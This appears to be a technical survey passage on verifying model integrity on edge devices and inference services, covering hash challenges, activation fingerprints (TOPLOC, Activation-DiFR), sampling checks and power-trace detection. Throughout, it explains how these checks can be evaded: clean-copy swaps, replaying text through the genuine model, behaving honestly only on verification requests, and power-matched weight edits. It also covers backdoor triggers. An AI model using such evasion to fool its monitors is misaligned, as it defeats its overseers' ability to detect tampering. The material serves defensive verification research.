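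A single-token check takes about as long as generating one token, so one check for every 100 tokens would add roughly 1% to the device's inference work. This excludes the time to change the weights, restore them and exchange messages. Zhang and colleagues report that AttestLLM, which reads hidden marks from a few layers at a time, added an average of 8% to 9% to the time per token at the same interval, but they tested larger models on a different board.

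### When the server and device compute differently

Rounding differences between chips can make an intact model fail the exact comparison. Alsharkawy and colleagues treat inference as deterministic and report no false-positive rate.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) multiplied the same matrices on three generations of NVIDIA data-centre cards. With NVIDIA's standard library, none of the seven test cases gave identical bits on all three cards. When the results from two cards differed, 88% to 99% of the output values were different, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. These differences are far too small to affect most answers, but a single one would change TrustSeed's hash.

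Even on the same chip, two programs can produce different outputs from the same model. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5 and changed only the routines that did the calculations. The hash of the output changed for all 1,000 images, but every predicted label stayed the same. If a software update made this switch on a device but not on the server, the device would fail every check.

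The simplest remedy is for the server to compute the reference on the same type of board with the same software. *EigenAI* (2026) similarly requires deterministic inference on GPUs to use a single hardware architecture. A company with several types of device would then need a reference machine for each type.

Another option is to fix the order of the calculations. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that calculate in an order set only by the size of the matrices, and these gave bit-identical results on all three cards. The routines cover the linear layers, which account for most of the computation, but not attention or normalisation. The researchers did not test them on a Jetson.

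Integer arithmetic avoids most rounding differences. In tests by Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 8-bit versions of the small classifier gave byte-identical outputs on four Raspberry Pi boards, with both sets of routines. Two larger classifiers did the same on two of the boards. But on some PC processors, a common instruction caps intermediate sums at 16 bits, so a PC server could get a different output from the boards. Quantised language models often keep attention and normalisation in floating point, so these findings may not apply to them.

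The server could accept small differences instead, but only if the device sent the signals themselves, because comparing two hashes doesn't show how close the original values were.

### A clean copy kept for the check

TrustSeed requires the TEE to change the right weights, keep the seed secret and sign the true result. The signals must also come from the model that customers use. The TEE can't guarantee this by itself, because the model and the inference are outside it.

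An attacker who controls the operating system could keep the original model in memory beside the altered one. For GPT-2 Medium, the second copy takes about 1.4 GB. When a challenge arrives, the attacker directs the TEE to the original. The TEE changes the chosen weights, the device runs that copy on the token, and the server gets the correct hash. The device then returns to serving customers with the altered model. If only a few weights differ, the attacker can instead restore them before the check and alter them again afterwards.

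Alsharkawy and colleagues consider a related attack, in which someone intercepts the changed weights and applies the changes to a clean copy. They argue that this would take long enough to cause a timeout, but they give no time limit and report no test. Surminski, Niesler and colleagues (2023) caution that attestation based on timing assumes the attacker can't speed up the measured calculation. In this case the margin could be small. Comparing two copies of GPT-2 Medium to find the changed weights means reading 2.8 GB, which takes about 40 ms at the 68 GB/s of a standard Jetson Orin Nano. Network delays alone may be that long when the server is on the internet. An attacker who gives the TEE the clean copy from the start doesn't have to find the changes, so a timeout is even less likely to stop him.

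Running the check's inference inside the TEE would stop an attacker from reading the changed weights or feeding the check false signals. On an ARM board, Zhang and colleagues found that splitting a model into pieces and running them in the TEE took, on average, about 5.7 times as long as ordinary inference for 4-bit models and 7.3 times for 8-bit models. A similar slowdown would cancel most or all of TrustSeed's speed advantage for GPT-2 Medium on the Orin Nano. Running the check in the TEE still wouldn't prove that the device uses the same model between checks. AttestLLM relies on its hypervisor for that.

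De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose a different way to detect changes between checks. Their design, RATA, adds a small circuit that records when a microcontroller's program memory last changed. The device includes this record in its signed response, so malware that erases itself just before a check still leaves a trace. If the memory hasn't changed since a valid check, the device can often save time by reporting the short record instead of processing the whole memory again.

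The same idea could let a device hash its model once and then report only whether anything had written to it. But RATA is for microcontrollers with about 64 KB of addressable memory, and a Jetson would need new hardware that also monitored writes by the GPU. RATA's circuit detects writes by monitoring their control signals, so it would miss a bit flipped by Rowhammer. TrustSeed could still detect that flip if it affected the signals for one of the server's random inputs.

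## Fingerprints of activations for language-model inference: TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR

TrustSeed hashes a language model's activations, so an intact model fails the check if the device rounds a single number differently from the server. Companies that run language models for customers (providers) use many kinds of hardware and can't guarantee identical rounding. Two methods from 2025, TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR, instead record a short summary of the activations that a verifier can compare approximately. They check the answers that customers receive, so they don't need special test inputs.

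### Verification by replay

Both methods rely on a verifier who has a trusted copy of the model and repeats the calculation:

1. The provider answers a query and records a fingerprint of the last hidden layer's activations while generating the text.
2. The provider sends the fingerprint along with the answer.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer into its own copy of the model and computes the same fingerprint.
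4. The verifier rejects the answer if the two fingerprints differ by more than a set tolerance.

The replay is faster than the original run. A model generates text one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole text and can process every token in a single pass, called prefill. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, estimate that prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

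Sending the activations themselves would take too much space. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them per token at this layer, or about 8 KB at two bytes each, so a 500-token answer would need 4 MB.

### Why intact models give different activations

Rounding on a GPU can be repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and gets identical bits every time. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, the lab explains that answers vary because servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch changes with demand.

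A different batch size can change the rounding by making the GPU choose another routine or split a long sum differently (*God Does Not Play Dice*, 2026). *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small errors pass through later layers and tokens until they change the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, although it always picked the most likely token. In a smaller GPU test in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs produced the same tokens as the first run.

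An edge device with one user normally handles one request at a time, so its batch size hardly varies. Its activations will still differ slightly from the verifier's, because the verifier probably uses a different type of chip and processes the whole text at once.

The tolerance has to be at least as large as these harmless differences between intact models, and any weight change with an effect smaller than the tolerance passes the check.

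Fixing the order of the additions, as Cooper and colleagues did, lowers the floor by removing the effect of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding routines that do this to SGLang, a program for serving language models. Karvonen and colleagues still expect a tolerance to be necessary where providers use different hardware or software.

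### TOPLOC: the largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise by recording only the 128 largest activations. Small activations often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error.

The researchers used bf16 in their tests, a 16-bit format that stores a number as a power of two (the exponent) and a 7-bit fraction (the mantissa). The number 5, for example, is 1.25 × 2². They compared the activations from generation and replay for 2,000 queries, 2,048 tokens into each answer. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values and 91.5% of all 4,096.

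#### Storing positions and values as a polynomial

The verifier needs the position and value of each recorded activation. Storing both directly takes six bytes per activation. TOPLOC saves space by storing only the coefficients of a polynomial that gives the right value at each position.

Suppose the two largest activations are at positions 2 and 5, and their stored values are 5 and 3. If we keep only the remainder after dividing by 11, this polynomial fits both:

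P(x) = 3x + 10

P(2) is 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11, and P(5) is 25, which leaves 3. The provider sends the coefficients 3 and 10. The verifier finds the two largest activations in its own run and evaluates P at their positions. If one of them is at position 4 instead, P(4) is 22, which leaves 0, a number unrelated to any real activation. An activation in the wrong place therefore usually produces a wrong value.

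TOPLOC's polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The divisor takes two more bytes, so a fingerprint takes 258 bytes. TOPLOC makes one fingerprint for every 32 new tokens, or about 8 bytes per token.

#### The tolerances

For each of the 128 values, the verifier checks whether the exponents match. If they do, it measures the difference between the mantissas in steps of 1/128. With bf16, it rejects the answer in any of these cases:

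- More than 38 exponents differ.
- The mean mantissa difference is more than 10 steps.
- The median mantissa difference is more than 8 steps.

These limits are fairly loose. The numbers 5 and 5.25 have the same exponent and differ by 8 steps, so an altered model could shift every recorded activation from 5 to 5.25, a change of 5%, and still pass.

#### Results

Ong and colleagues tested language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on NVIDIA A100 data-centre cards and RTX 4090 desktop cards. They also varied the software routine that computes attention.

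| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the attention routine | At most 28 |
| A hidden three-word instruction in the prompt | At least 67 |
| Longer hidden instructions | At least 74 |
| The model | At least 125 |

The researchers claim 100% accuracy with no false positives because the limit of 38 separates the intact runs from the altered ones. However, they chose the limits after analysing the errors in some of the same tests, so new hardware could produce more errors than the limits allow.

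The claim also covers only large changes. In the precision test, the provider used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and the verifier detected this when it replayed the text in 32-bit precision. The margin for 8-bit floating point (FP8) was small, and Ong and colleagues warn that detecting it may require the provider and verifier to use the same device and attention routine. They expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a swapped model.

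*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested TOPLOC against a provider trying to save money. TOPLOC detected 97% of cases when the provider skipped layers, 73% when it replaced weights with a simpler approximation, and 62% when it used 4-bit integers. Baser and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the results are consistent with TOPLOC's loose tolerances. They point out that a change in an early layer can leave the largest final activations almost unchanged.

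### Activation-DiFR: a random projection

Activation-DiFR uses all the activations and compresses them into a few numbers. The provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P, which has one row for each number in the fingerprint. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If a is the list of activations, the fingerprint is:

f = Pa

The verifier computes its own fingerprint, f′, and measures its straight-line distance from f, ‖f − f′‖. For example, with four activations, the matrix could have the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The first fingerprint number is then half the sum of all four, and the second is half the sum after reversing the signs of the second and fourth activations.

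| Provider's activations | Fingerprint | Distance from verifier's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, −4, 8 (same as the verifier's) | 6, −4 | 0 |
| 6.02, 2, −4, 7.98 (rounding) | 6, −3.98 | 0.02 |
| 6, 3, −4, 8 (altered) | 6.5, −4.5 | 0.71 |
| 6, 3, −4, 7 (altered) | 6, −4 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the check would accept the rounding error and reject the first alteration. It would miss the second alteration because the two changes cancel out in both numbers. With thousands of activations and a random matrix, complete cancellation is very unlikely.

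On average, the projection shrinks the squared distance in proportion to the length of the list, so going from 4,096 activations to 8 numbers divides it by 512. Rounding noise and the effect of altered weights shrink by the same factor, so the verifier can still tell them apart. A shorter fingerprint gives a less precise estimate of the original distance, but the verifier can average over several tokens.

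#### Results

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. They ran unaltered models on A100 and H200 data-centre GPUs to measure the noise. The altered versions had 4-bit weights or an 8-bit key-value cache.

They report detection as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an altered batch of tokens gets a higher score than an intact one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A stricter version counts only settings with a false-positive rate below 1%. The table gives the stricter figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

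| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The abstract reports an AUC above 0.999 with two tokens, but this is the ordinary AUC, which can be misleading here. Changing the seed for random sampling doesn't alter the activations for a given text, so a test for a changed seed should score 0.5. It scored about 0.86 on the ordinary measure and 0.51 on the stricter one. The intact examples came from several hardware setups and each altered version from only one, so the test partly detected the hardware.

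Activation-DiFR also sends less data than TOPLOC. To detect the 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B at a stricter AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, the figures rose to 7.25 bytes for Activation-DiFR and 32 bytes for TOPLOC.

In this comparison, TOPLOC's recorded values also detected 4-bit weights after a few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues averaged TOPLOC's measurements and set a separate threshold for each model, while the original method applies one set of limits to all models that use the same number format. These changes probably explain much of the gap between this result and the 62% that Baser and colleagues found.

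### Token-DiFR: checking the text alone

Karvonen and colleagues also propose a check that needs no activations from the provider. A language model scores each possible next token. Common serving software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed for the noise, it can work out which token the intact model should have picked.

When the provider's token differs from the verifier's, Token-DiFR subtracts the verifier's total for the provider's token from the verifier's highest total. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.3 for "Helium", 7.2 for "Neon" and 3.1 for "Oxygen". If the provider returned "Neon", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned "Oxygen", the gap is 4.2, which is much more suspicious.

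Token-DiFR needs far more text because most tokens match even when the model has changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the intact model matched on about 99% of tokens, the version with an 8-bit cache on 97%, and the 4-bit version on 92%. Detecting 4-bit weights took roughly 100 to 500 tokens for the two smaller models, and detecting an 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000.

A single token that the verifier's sampling settings would have excluded doesn't prove tampering. About 4 in 10,000 tokens from the intact Llama model were of this kind. At that rate, roughly 18% of its 500-token answers would contain at least one.

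Software differences can create a high noise floor. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intact copy running on different software from the verifier's, Hugging Face's Transformers library, matched the verifier on only 95% of tokens, while a copy with an 8-bit cache matched on 96%. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model. When they included those runs, the 8-bit cache became hard to detect.

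### Flipped bits and edited layers

The smallest weight change in the two papers' main results is a conversion to lower precision, which affects nearly every weight. Neither paper tests a few flipped bits or an edit to a single layer, so the effect of these smaller changes has to be estimated from how the methods work.

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR would almost certainly miss a bit flip that changes one 8-bit weight by a single step, such as from 5 to 4. If a layer adds up 4,096 products with random signs to compute each output, the sum is typically about 64 times as large as one product. If a typical weight is also about 30 steps from zero, the flip changes one output by about 0.05%. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so the stored output usually stays exactly the same.

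Flipping the weight's top bit changes it by 128 steps and changes one of the layer's thousands of outputs by about 7%. Much of this effect may disappear before the last layer. TrustSeed missed about three in ten random top-bit flips even with an exact comparison, so methods with a tolerance should miss more. But a flip that makes the model produce nonsense changes the final activations drastically, so TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR should both detect it within a few tokens.

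An edit to a whole layer falls in between. If a provider converted only one of Llama's 32 layers to 4 bits, and the errors from different layers added up independently, the final activations would shift by about 18% (1/√32) as much as if it had converted the whole model. Averaging over more tokens could reveal this shift if the provider and verifier use the same hardware, but not if differences between their chips shift the activations by a similar amount, because those differences don't average out.

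Replay works better than fixed test inputs against an edit that affects only prompts with a secret trigger, because the verifier replays real queries, which can include the trigger. The model computes its token probabilities from the final activations, so the edit can't replace a confident answer without changing those activations. However, the verifier has to sample a query that contains the trigger. If it replays 1% of answers and the attacker uses the trigger ten times, the chance of replaying at least one of those answers is about 10%.

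TOPLOC could still miss an edit that changes a single word of the output, because it records activations only once every 32 tokens. The verifier replays the provider's text, including the changed word, so the activations for later tokens may match again.

Replay can also detect faults outside the weights. The verifier rebuilds the key-value cache from the text, so the comparison could reveal a bit flip in the provider's cache, like the one that changed "Helium" to "Oxygen" in Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests.

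### Providers that replay the text themselves

A matching fingerprint shows that the original model can produce these activations from this text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the original, and send those activations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore calls such methods proofs of reconstructability.

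Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the financial reason to cheat, because the provider still has to run the original model. The argument is only partly convincing, since prefill is several times cheaper than generating the text. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to change the answers and doesn't care about the cost.

Token-DiFR makes this harder because the text must also match the sampling seed. With the seed fixed, only rounding differences can change which token the intact model picks, so it could have picked only a few tokens at each position. If a provider doesn't support shared seeds, the verifier can still test its output by turning off random sampling. But a dishonest provider could use the correct model only for such requests.

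In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public Llama 3.1 8B services this way. Two of the high-scoring services used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference. A service with the correct weights can therefore still get a high score if its settings differ.

### Costs for the device and the verifier

Fingerprinting adds little work for the provider. For Llama-2-13B, TOPLOC added 0.26 ms per token and needed about 10 KB of GPU memory. Computing an eight-number Activation-DiFR fingerprint takes 32,768 multiplications, compared with about 8 billion for Llama 3.1 8B to process a token. The matrix used to compute the fingerprint takes up 64 KB at two bytes per entry.

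TOPLOC fingerprints for a 500-token answer take up about 4 KB, so they can be sent even over a slow connection. The verifier also needs the full prompt and answer to replay the inference. Many people run a model on their own device to keep their text private, and sharing it with a verifier would remove that benefit.

The verifier needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model. The weights of Llama-2-13B take 26 GB at two bytes each, and Baser and colleagues report 71 GB of GPU memory for TOPLOC's verifier. The serving software may have reserved some of that memory in advance. Ong and colleagues found that validation took 81 ms. At that speed, if 10,000 devices each gave ten answers an hour and the owner replayed 1% of the answers, the verifier would need about 81 seconds of GPU time per hour.

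The verifier must also run the same quantised version of the model as the devices. If a device has an approved 4-bit model and the verifier uses the 16-bit original, Activation-DiFR will flag the device after a few tokens. Neither team tested embedded hardware, so an owner would first have to measure the numerical noise between the device's chip and the verifier's.

As with TrustSeed, an attacker who controls the device can keep a clean copy of the model and use it to produce the fingerprints.

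If the device's software is trustworthy and the owner is worried only about flipped bits in the weights, hashing the weights is better, because it detects every changed bit and sends no private text. Replay is more useful when the owner can't trust or reach the machine's memory, or wants to check the whole calculation as well as the weights.

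## Detecting altered models from power consumption: Michscan

TrustSeed, TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR rely on signals that the device itself reports, so an attacker who controls its software can fake them. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) instead uses power measurements from a separate instrument to check small neural networks on microcontrollers without reading the weights.

Michscan is designed for a customer who buys a device with a licensed model inside. The customer can send inputs and see outputs, but the licence hides the weights. Sensitive test inputs usually require the model owner's help, and the owner may refuse for fear of revealing how the model works. But the customer owns the hardware and can attach a power meter to it. Michscan assumes that the attacker gets access only after delivery, when the device is in use.

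### Why power use depends on the weights

A chip draws extra current when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, and the number of circuits that switch depends on the data. A common way to estimate this roughly is to count the 1s in each binary number the chip handles. The table shows this count for the weight 5 and two altered versions, each multiplied by an activation of 3.

| Weight | Stored byte | 1s in the byte | Product | 1s in the product (16 bits) |
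|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00000101 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 00000100 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| −123 | 10000101 | 3 | −369 | 12 |

To measure the current, Paul and Zuzak put a 10-ohm resistor in the chip's supply line. If the current rises by 1 milliamp, the voltage across the resistor rises by 10 millivolts. A converter records this voltage 96 million times a second, producing a series of numbers called a power trace.

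Attackers already use such measurements to steal weights. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes how to recover a 32-bit weight from power traces, and *Kraken* (2026) applies a similar method to a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Defenders can use the same signals because different firmware routines leave repeatable patterns, as *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains.

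Power consumption can reveal some changes that outputs can't, such as a change to a weight that is multiplied by an activation of zero. The processor normally still loads the altered weight from memory, which uses a slightly different amount of power than loading the original would.

### Recording the reference

The tests used an STM32F303RC, a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M4 core and 256 KB of flash memory. It ran four small models, which recognised spoken keywords, sorted images into two classes, classified small photos and read handwritten digits. The paper calls the photo classifier ResNet-20, but that network has about 270,000 weights, which wouldn't fit in the flash at one byte each, so the researchers probably used a smaller version.

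Before the device goes into use, the customer prepares the reference as follows:

1. Run the model 500 times on the same input and record a power trace each time.
2. Filter the traces to keep only frequencies within 1% of 225 kHz.
3. Choose one filtered trace at random as the template.
4. Calculate the correlation between the template and each of the other 499 traces.

The correlation is 1 if two traces rise and fall in perfect proportion and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The 499 results show how much an unaltered model's traces normally vary.

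The filter is necessary because noise hides the differences. Without it, Paul and Zuzak had to average 150 traces to distinguish an altered model from the original. They chose 225 kHz because it was the strongest repeating signal in their traces. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), a later study of the same type of chip, filtered at 26.25 MHz, more than 100 times higher. The right frequency seems to depend on the measuring setup as well as the chip, so each new setup needs its own analysis.

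Michscan's filter is so narrow that it leaves something close to a single sine wave. The correlation then depends mostly on whether two waves line up in time, so small timing differences could affect it as much as the amount of power used.

Paul and Zuzak suggest using model signing and audit trails to establish that the model is correct when the customer records the reference. The customer therefore still has to trust the owner at the start, although Paul and Zuzak present Michscan as not requiring a trustworthy owner.

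### The Mann-Whitney U-test

To check the device later, the customer runs the same input at least five more times, filters the new traces and calculates their correlations with the template. The Mann-Whitney U-test then estimates how likely chance alone is to produce a difference this large between the new correlations and the reference ones.

The test sorts all the values from lowest to highest and numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on. These numbers are the ranks. With n₁ new readings, n₂ reference readings and a total rank of R₁ for the new readings:

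U = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R₁

U is the number of pairs in which the new reading is lower than the reference reading. Suppose the reference readings are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98.

| New readings | Ranks | U, out of 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 15 |
| 0.81, 0.84, 0.86, 0.87, 0.89 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 25 |

If nothing has changed, U should be around half the number of pairs, so 15 is unremarkable. A result of 25 means every new reading is below every reference reading. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten ranks belong to the new readings, all equally likely if the model is unaltered. The P-value for this result is the chance that the new readings are all lowest or all highest, which is 2/252, or about 0.8%.

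With 499 reference readings, the smallest possible P-value for five new readings is about 1 in 130 billion, so Michscan can use a very strict threshold. The paper gives this threshold both as 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and as 10⁻⁵%, or 1 in 10 million. At 1 in 100,000, Michscan raises an alarm for low readings only if the five new readings are each lower than about 478 of the 499 reference readings on average.

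The P-value has to be exact. Statistical software often uses an approximation meant for large samples, but with five new readings the approximate P-value cannot fall below about 1 in 8,500, which is too high for Michscan ever to raise an alarm.

### Detection in tests

Paul and Zuzak made 100 altered versions of each model for each of these attacks:

- BadNets, which retrains the whole model to misclassify inputs that contain a small trigger
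- poisoning, which fine-tunes only the last layer on wrongly labelled data
- a bit-flip attack, which changes four weights in the last layer

The check measured power only while the chip was computing the last layer. With five readings, Paul and Zuzak detected all 1,200 altered models and had no false positives in 400 checks of unaltered ones. Ten readings gave the same results.

At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, hourly checks should produce a false alarm about once every 11 years. But 400 checks are too few to confirm this. The true rate could be as high as about 0.75%, or one false alarm every five or six days.

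The P-value also accounts only for random variation between independent readings. If the chip warms up before a check, all five readings may shift together, and the test will give a low P-value even if the model hasn't changed. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that component failures and environmental changes can trigger an alarm.

The results with three readings are harder to explain. The table shows how many of 100 cases Michscan flagged as altered.

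| Model | BadNets | Poisoning | Bit-flip attack | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | 78 | 43 | 16 | 77 |
| Two-class images | 61 | 52 | 27 | 48 |
| Small photos | 84 | 77 | 15 | 54 |
| Handwritten digits | 59 | 47 | 9 | 26 |

Michscan flagged unaltered models more often than models with flipped bits in all four cases. Paul and Zuzak attribute the poor results to the small sample, since the U-test normally needs at least five readings. A small sample should make changes harder to detect, but it shouldn't raise the false-positive rate from about 1 in 100,000 to between 26% and 77%. Either the readings varied in ways the test doesn't allow for, or the researchers flagged models by a different method from the one they describe. The perfect results with five readings therefore need independent confirmation.

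### The smallest change

The smallest alteration in the tests was one changed bit in the second layer of the handwriting model. Paul and Zuzak generated 100 such changes at random, along with 100 changes to a single weight and 100 to a whole layer. With five readings, Michscan detected all 300, whether it measured the altered layer or any later one. Larger changes gave lower P-values.

Michscan surprisingly detected every single-bit change from the last layer's power use. If a weight changes from 5 to 4, rounding or an inactive neuron can remove the effect before it reaches the last layer. The chip then performs the same calculations there as before, so its power use shouldn't change. TrustSeed missed some random flips, probably for similar reasons. The paper doesn't specify which bits changed or how the model stored its weights. If most of the changes were large, that would explain the result.

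Measuring the altered layer itself avoids this problem, but the difference is tiny. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, measured another Cortex-M4 chip while it computed a neuron with 784 inputs. They changed only one input, which alters one product, much as changing its weight would. They needed about 20,000 traces in each group to detect the difference consistently.

Their program shuffled the order of the multiplications to hide such differences, so the result doesn't contradict Michscan's. But Mikulec and colleagues also alternated between the two groups while recording, so that slow changes in the equipment affected both equally. The Michscan paper doesn't mention this precaution. If Paul and Zuzak recorded the altered models later than the unaltered one, some of the difference they measured could have come from drift.

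### Attackers who know about the check

An attacker who knows about the power check could look for weight changes that have little effect on power. For example, changing a weight from 5 to −127 turns 00000101 into 10000001, which still contains two 1s. Matching the number of 1s may not be enough to hide the change, because it could still affect the product or how many circuits switch from one value to the next. Even so, a high detection rate for changes chosen without regard to power doesn't show how well the method detects changes chosen to match the trace.

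The Michscan tests didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector. The AdvScan study did, but it concerned manipulated inputs, not altered weights. Its attacker weakened the manipulation until the detector stopped flagging it, but didn't try to imitate the normal power trace. In 500 attempts with each type of attack, the manipulation no longer fooled the model by the time it escaped detection.

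Michscan always uses the same input, so an attacker could also program the device to detect that input and switch to a clean copy of the model, although some microcontrollers don't have enough memory for a second copy.

### Recognising copied models

A company looking for stolen copies of its model needs a signal that stays similar after a thief fine-tunes the model or moves it to different hardware, while an integrity check needs a signal that changes when a single weight does. A good clone detector should therefore ignore a change to one weight, which is the kind of change Michscan has to detect.

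Power traces depend on the chip and software as well as the weights, so two devices running identical weights can produce different traces. This makes traces hard to use for finding copies of a model. Michscan avoids this problem by comparing each device only with its own earlier traces.

### Equipment, access and calibration

Michscan needs a resistor in the supply line, a fast converter and a computer to analyse the traces. Someone has to fit the resistor, so the method can't check a model on a remote server unless the provider shares detailed power measurements. No other programs should run on the chip during the check, because they would change the trace.

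In the tests, the device signalled the start and end of each layer so that the traces lined up. A customer who can't modify the licensed software would have to find these points from patterns in the trace. Paul and Zuzak suggest ways of doing this but didn't test them.

Each check adds only five inferences to the device's load, and these can run when the device is idle. Hashing the whole flash would also take only about an eighth of a second at the microcontroller speed assumed earlier, and it would detect any changed bit. A program can hash weights without revealing them, so Michscan is mainly useful when the customer can't run a trusted program on the chip.

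AdvScan gives some idea of how long the analysis takes. Paul and Zuzak compared analysis on the chip with analysis on a second board, using one 10 KB trace of 5,000 samples. The figures for the second board include calculated transfer times.

| Where the analysis runs | Total time, including inference |
|---|---|
| On the same chip | 2.6 ms |
| Second board, 8 Mbit/s connection | 12.6 ms |
| Second board, 400 kbit/s connection | 228 ms |
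| Second board, 115.2 kbit/s connection | 871 ms |

Inference accounts for only 0.96 ms of each total. At the chip's top speed of 72 MHz, that is about 69,000 clock cycles, far too few for a network like ResNet-20, so the figure probably covers one layer or a very small model. The chip's converter takes about 5 million samples a second, too few to record a 26.25 MHz signal directly. If the analysis runs on the same chip, an attacker who controls the software can falsify the result, which removes the main advantage of measuring power.

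Calibration takes the most work. Each device needs its own 500 reference traces, and the customer has to record them again after every model update, so 10,000 devices would need 5 million traces per update. Ageing also changes a chip's power use, so Paul and Zuzak recommend periodic recalibration. Before each recalibration, the customer would have to reinstall the correct model or verify the installed one some other way, because an altered model would otherwise become the new reference.
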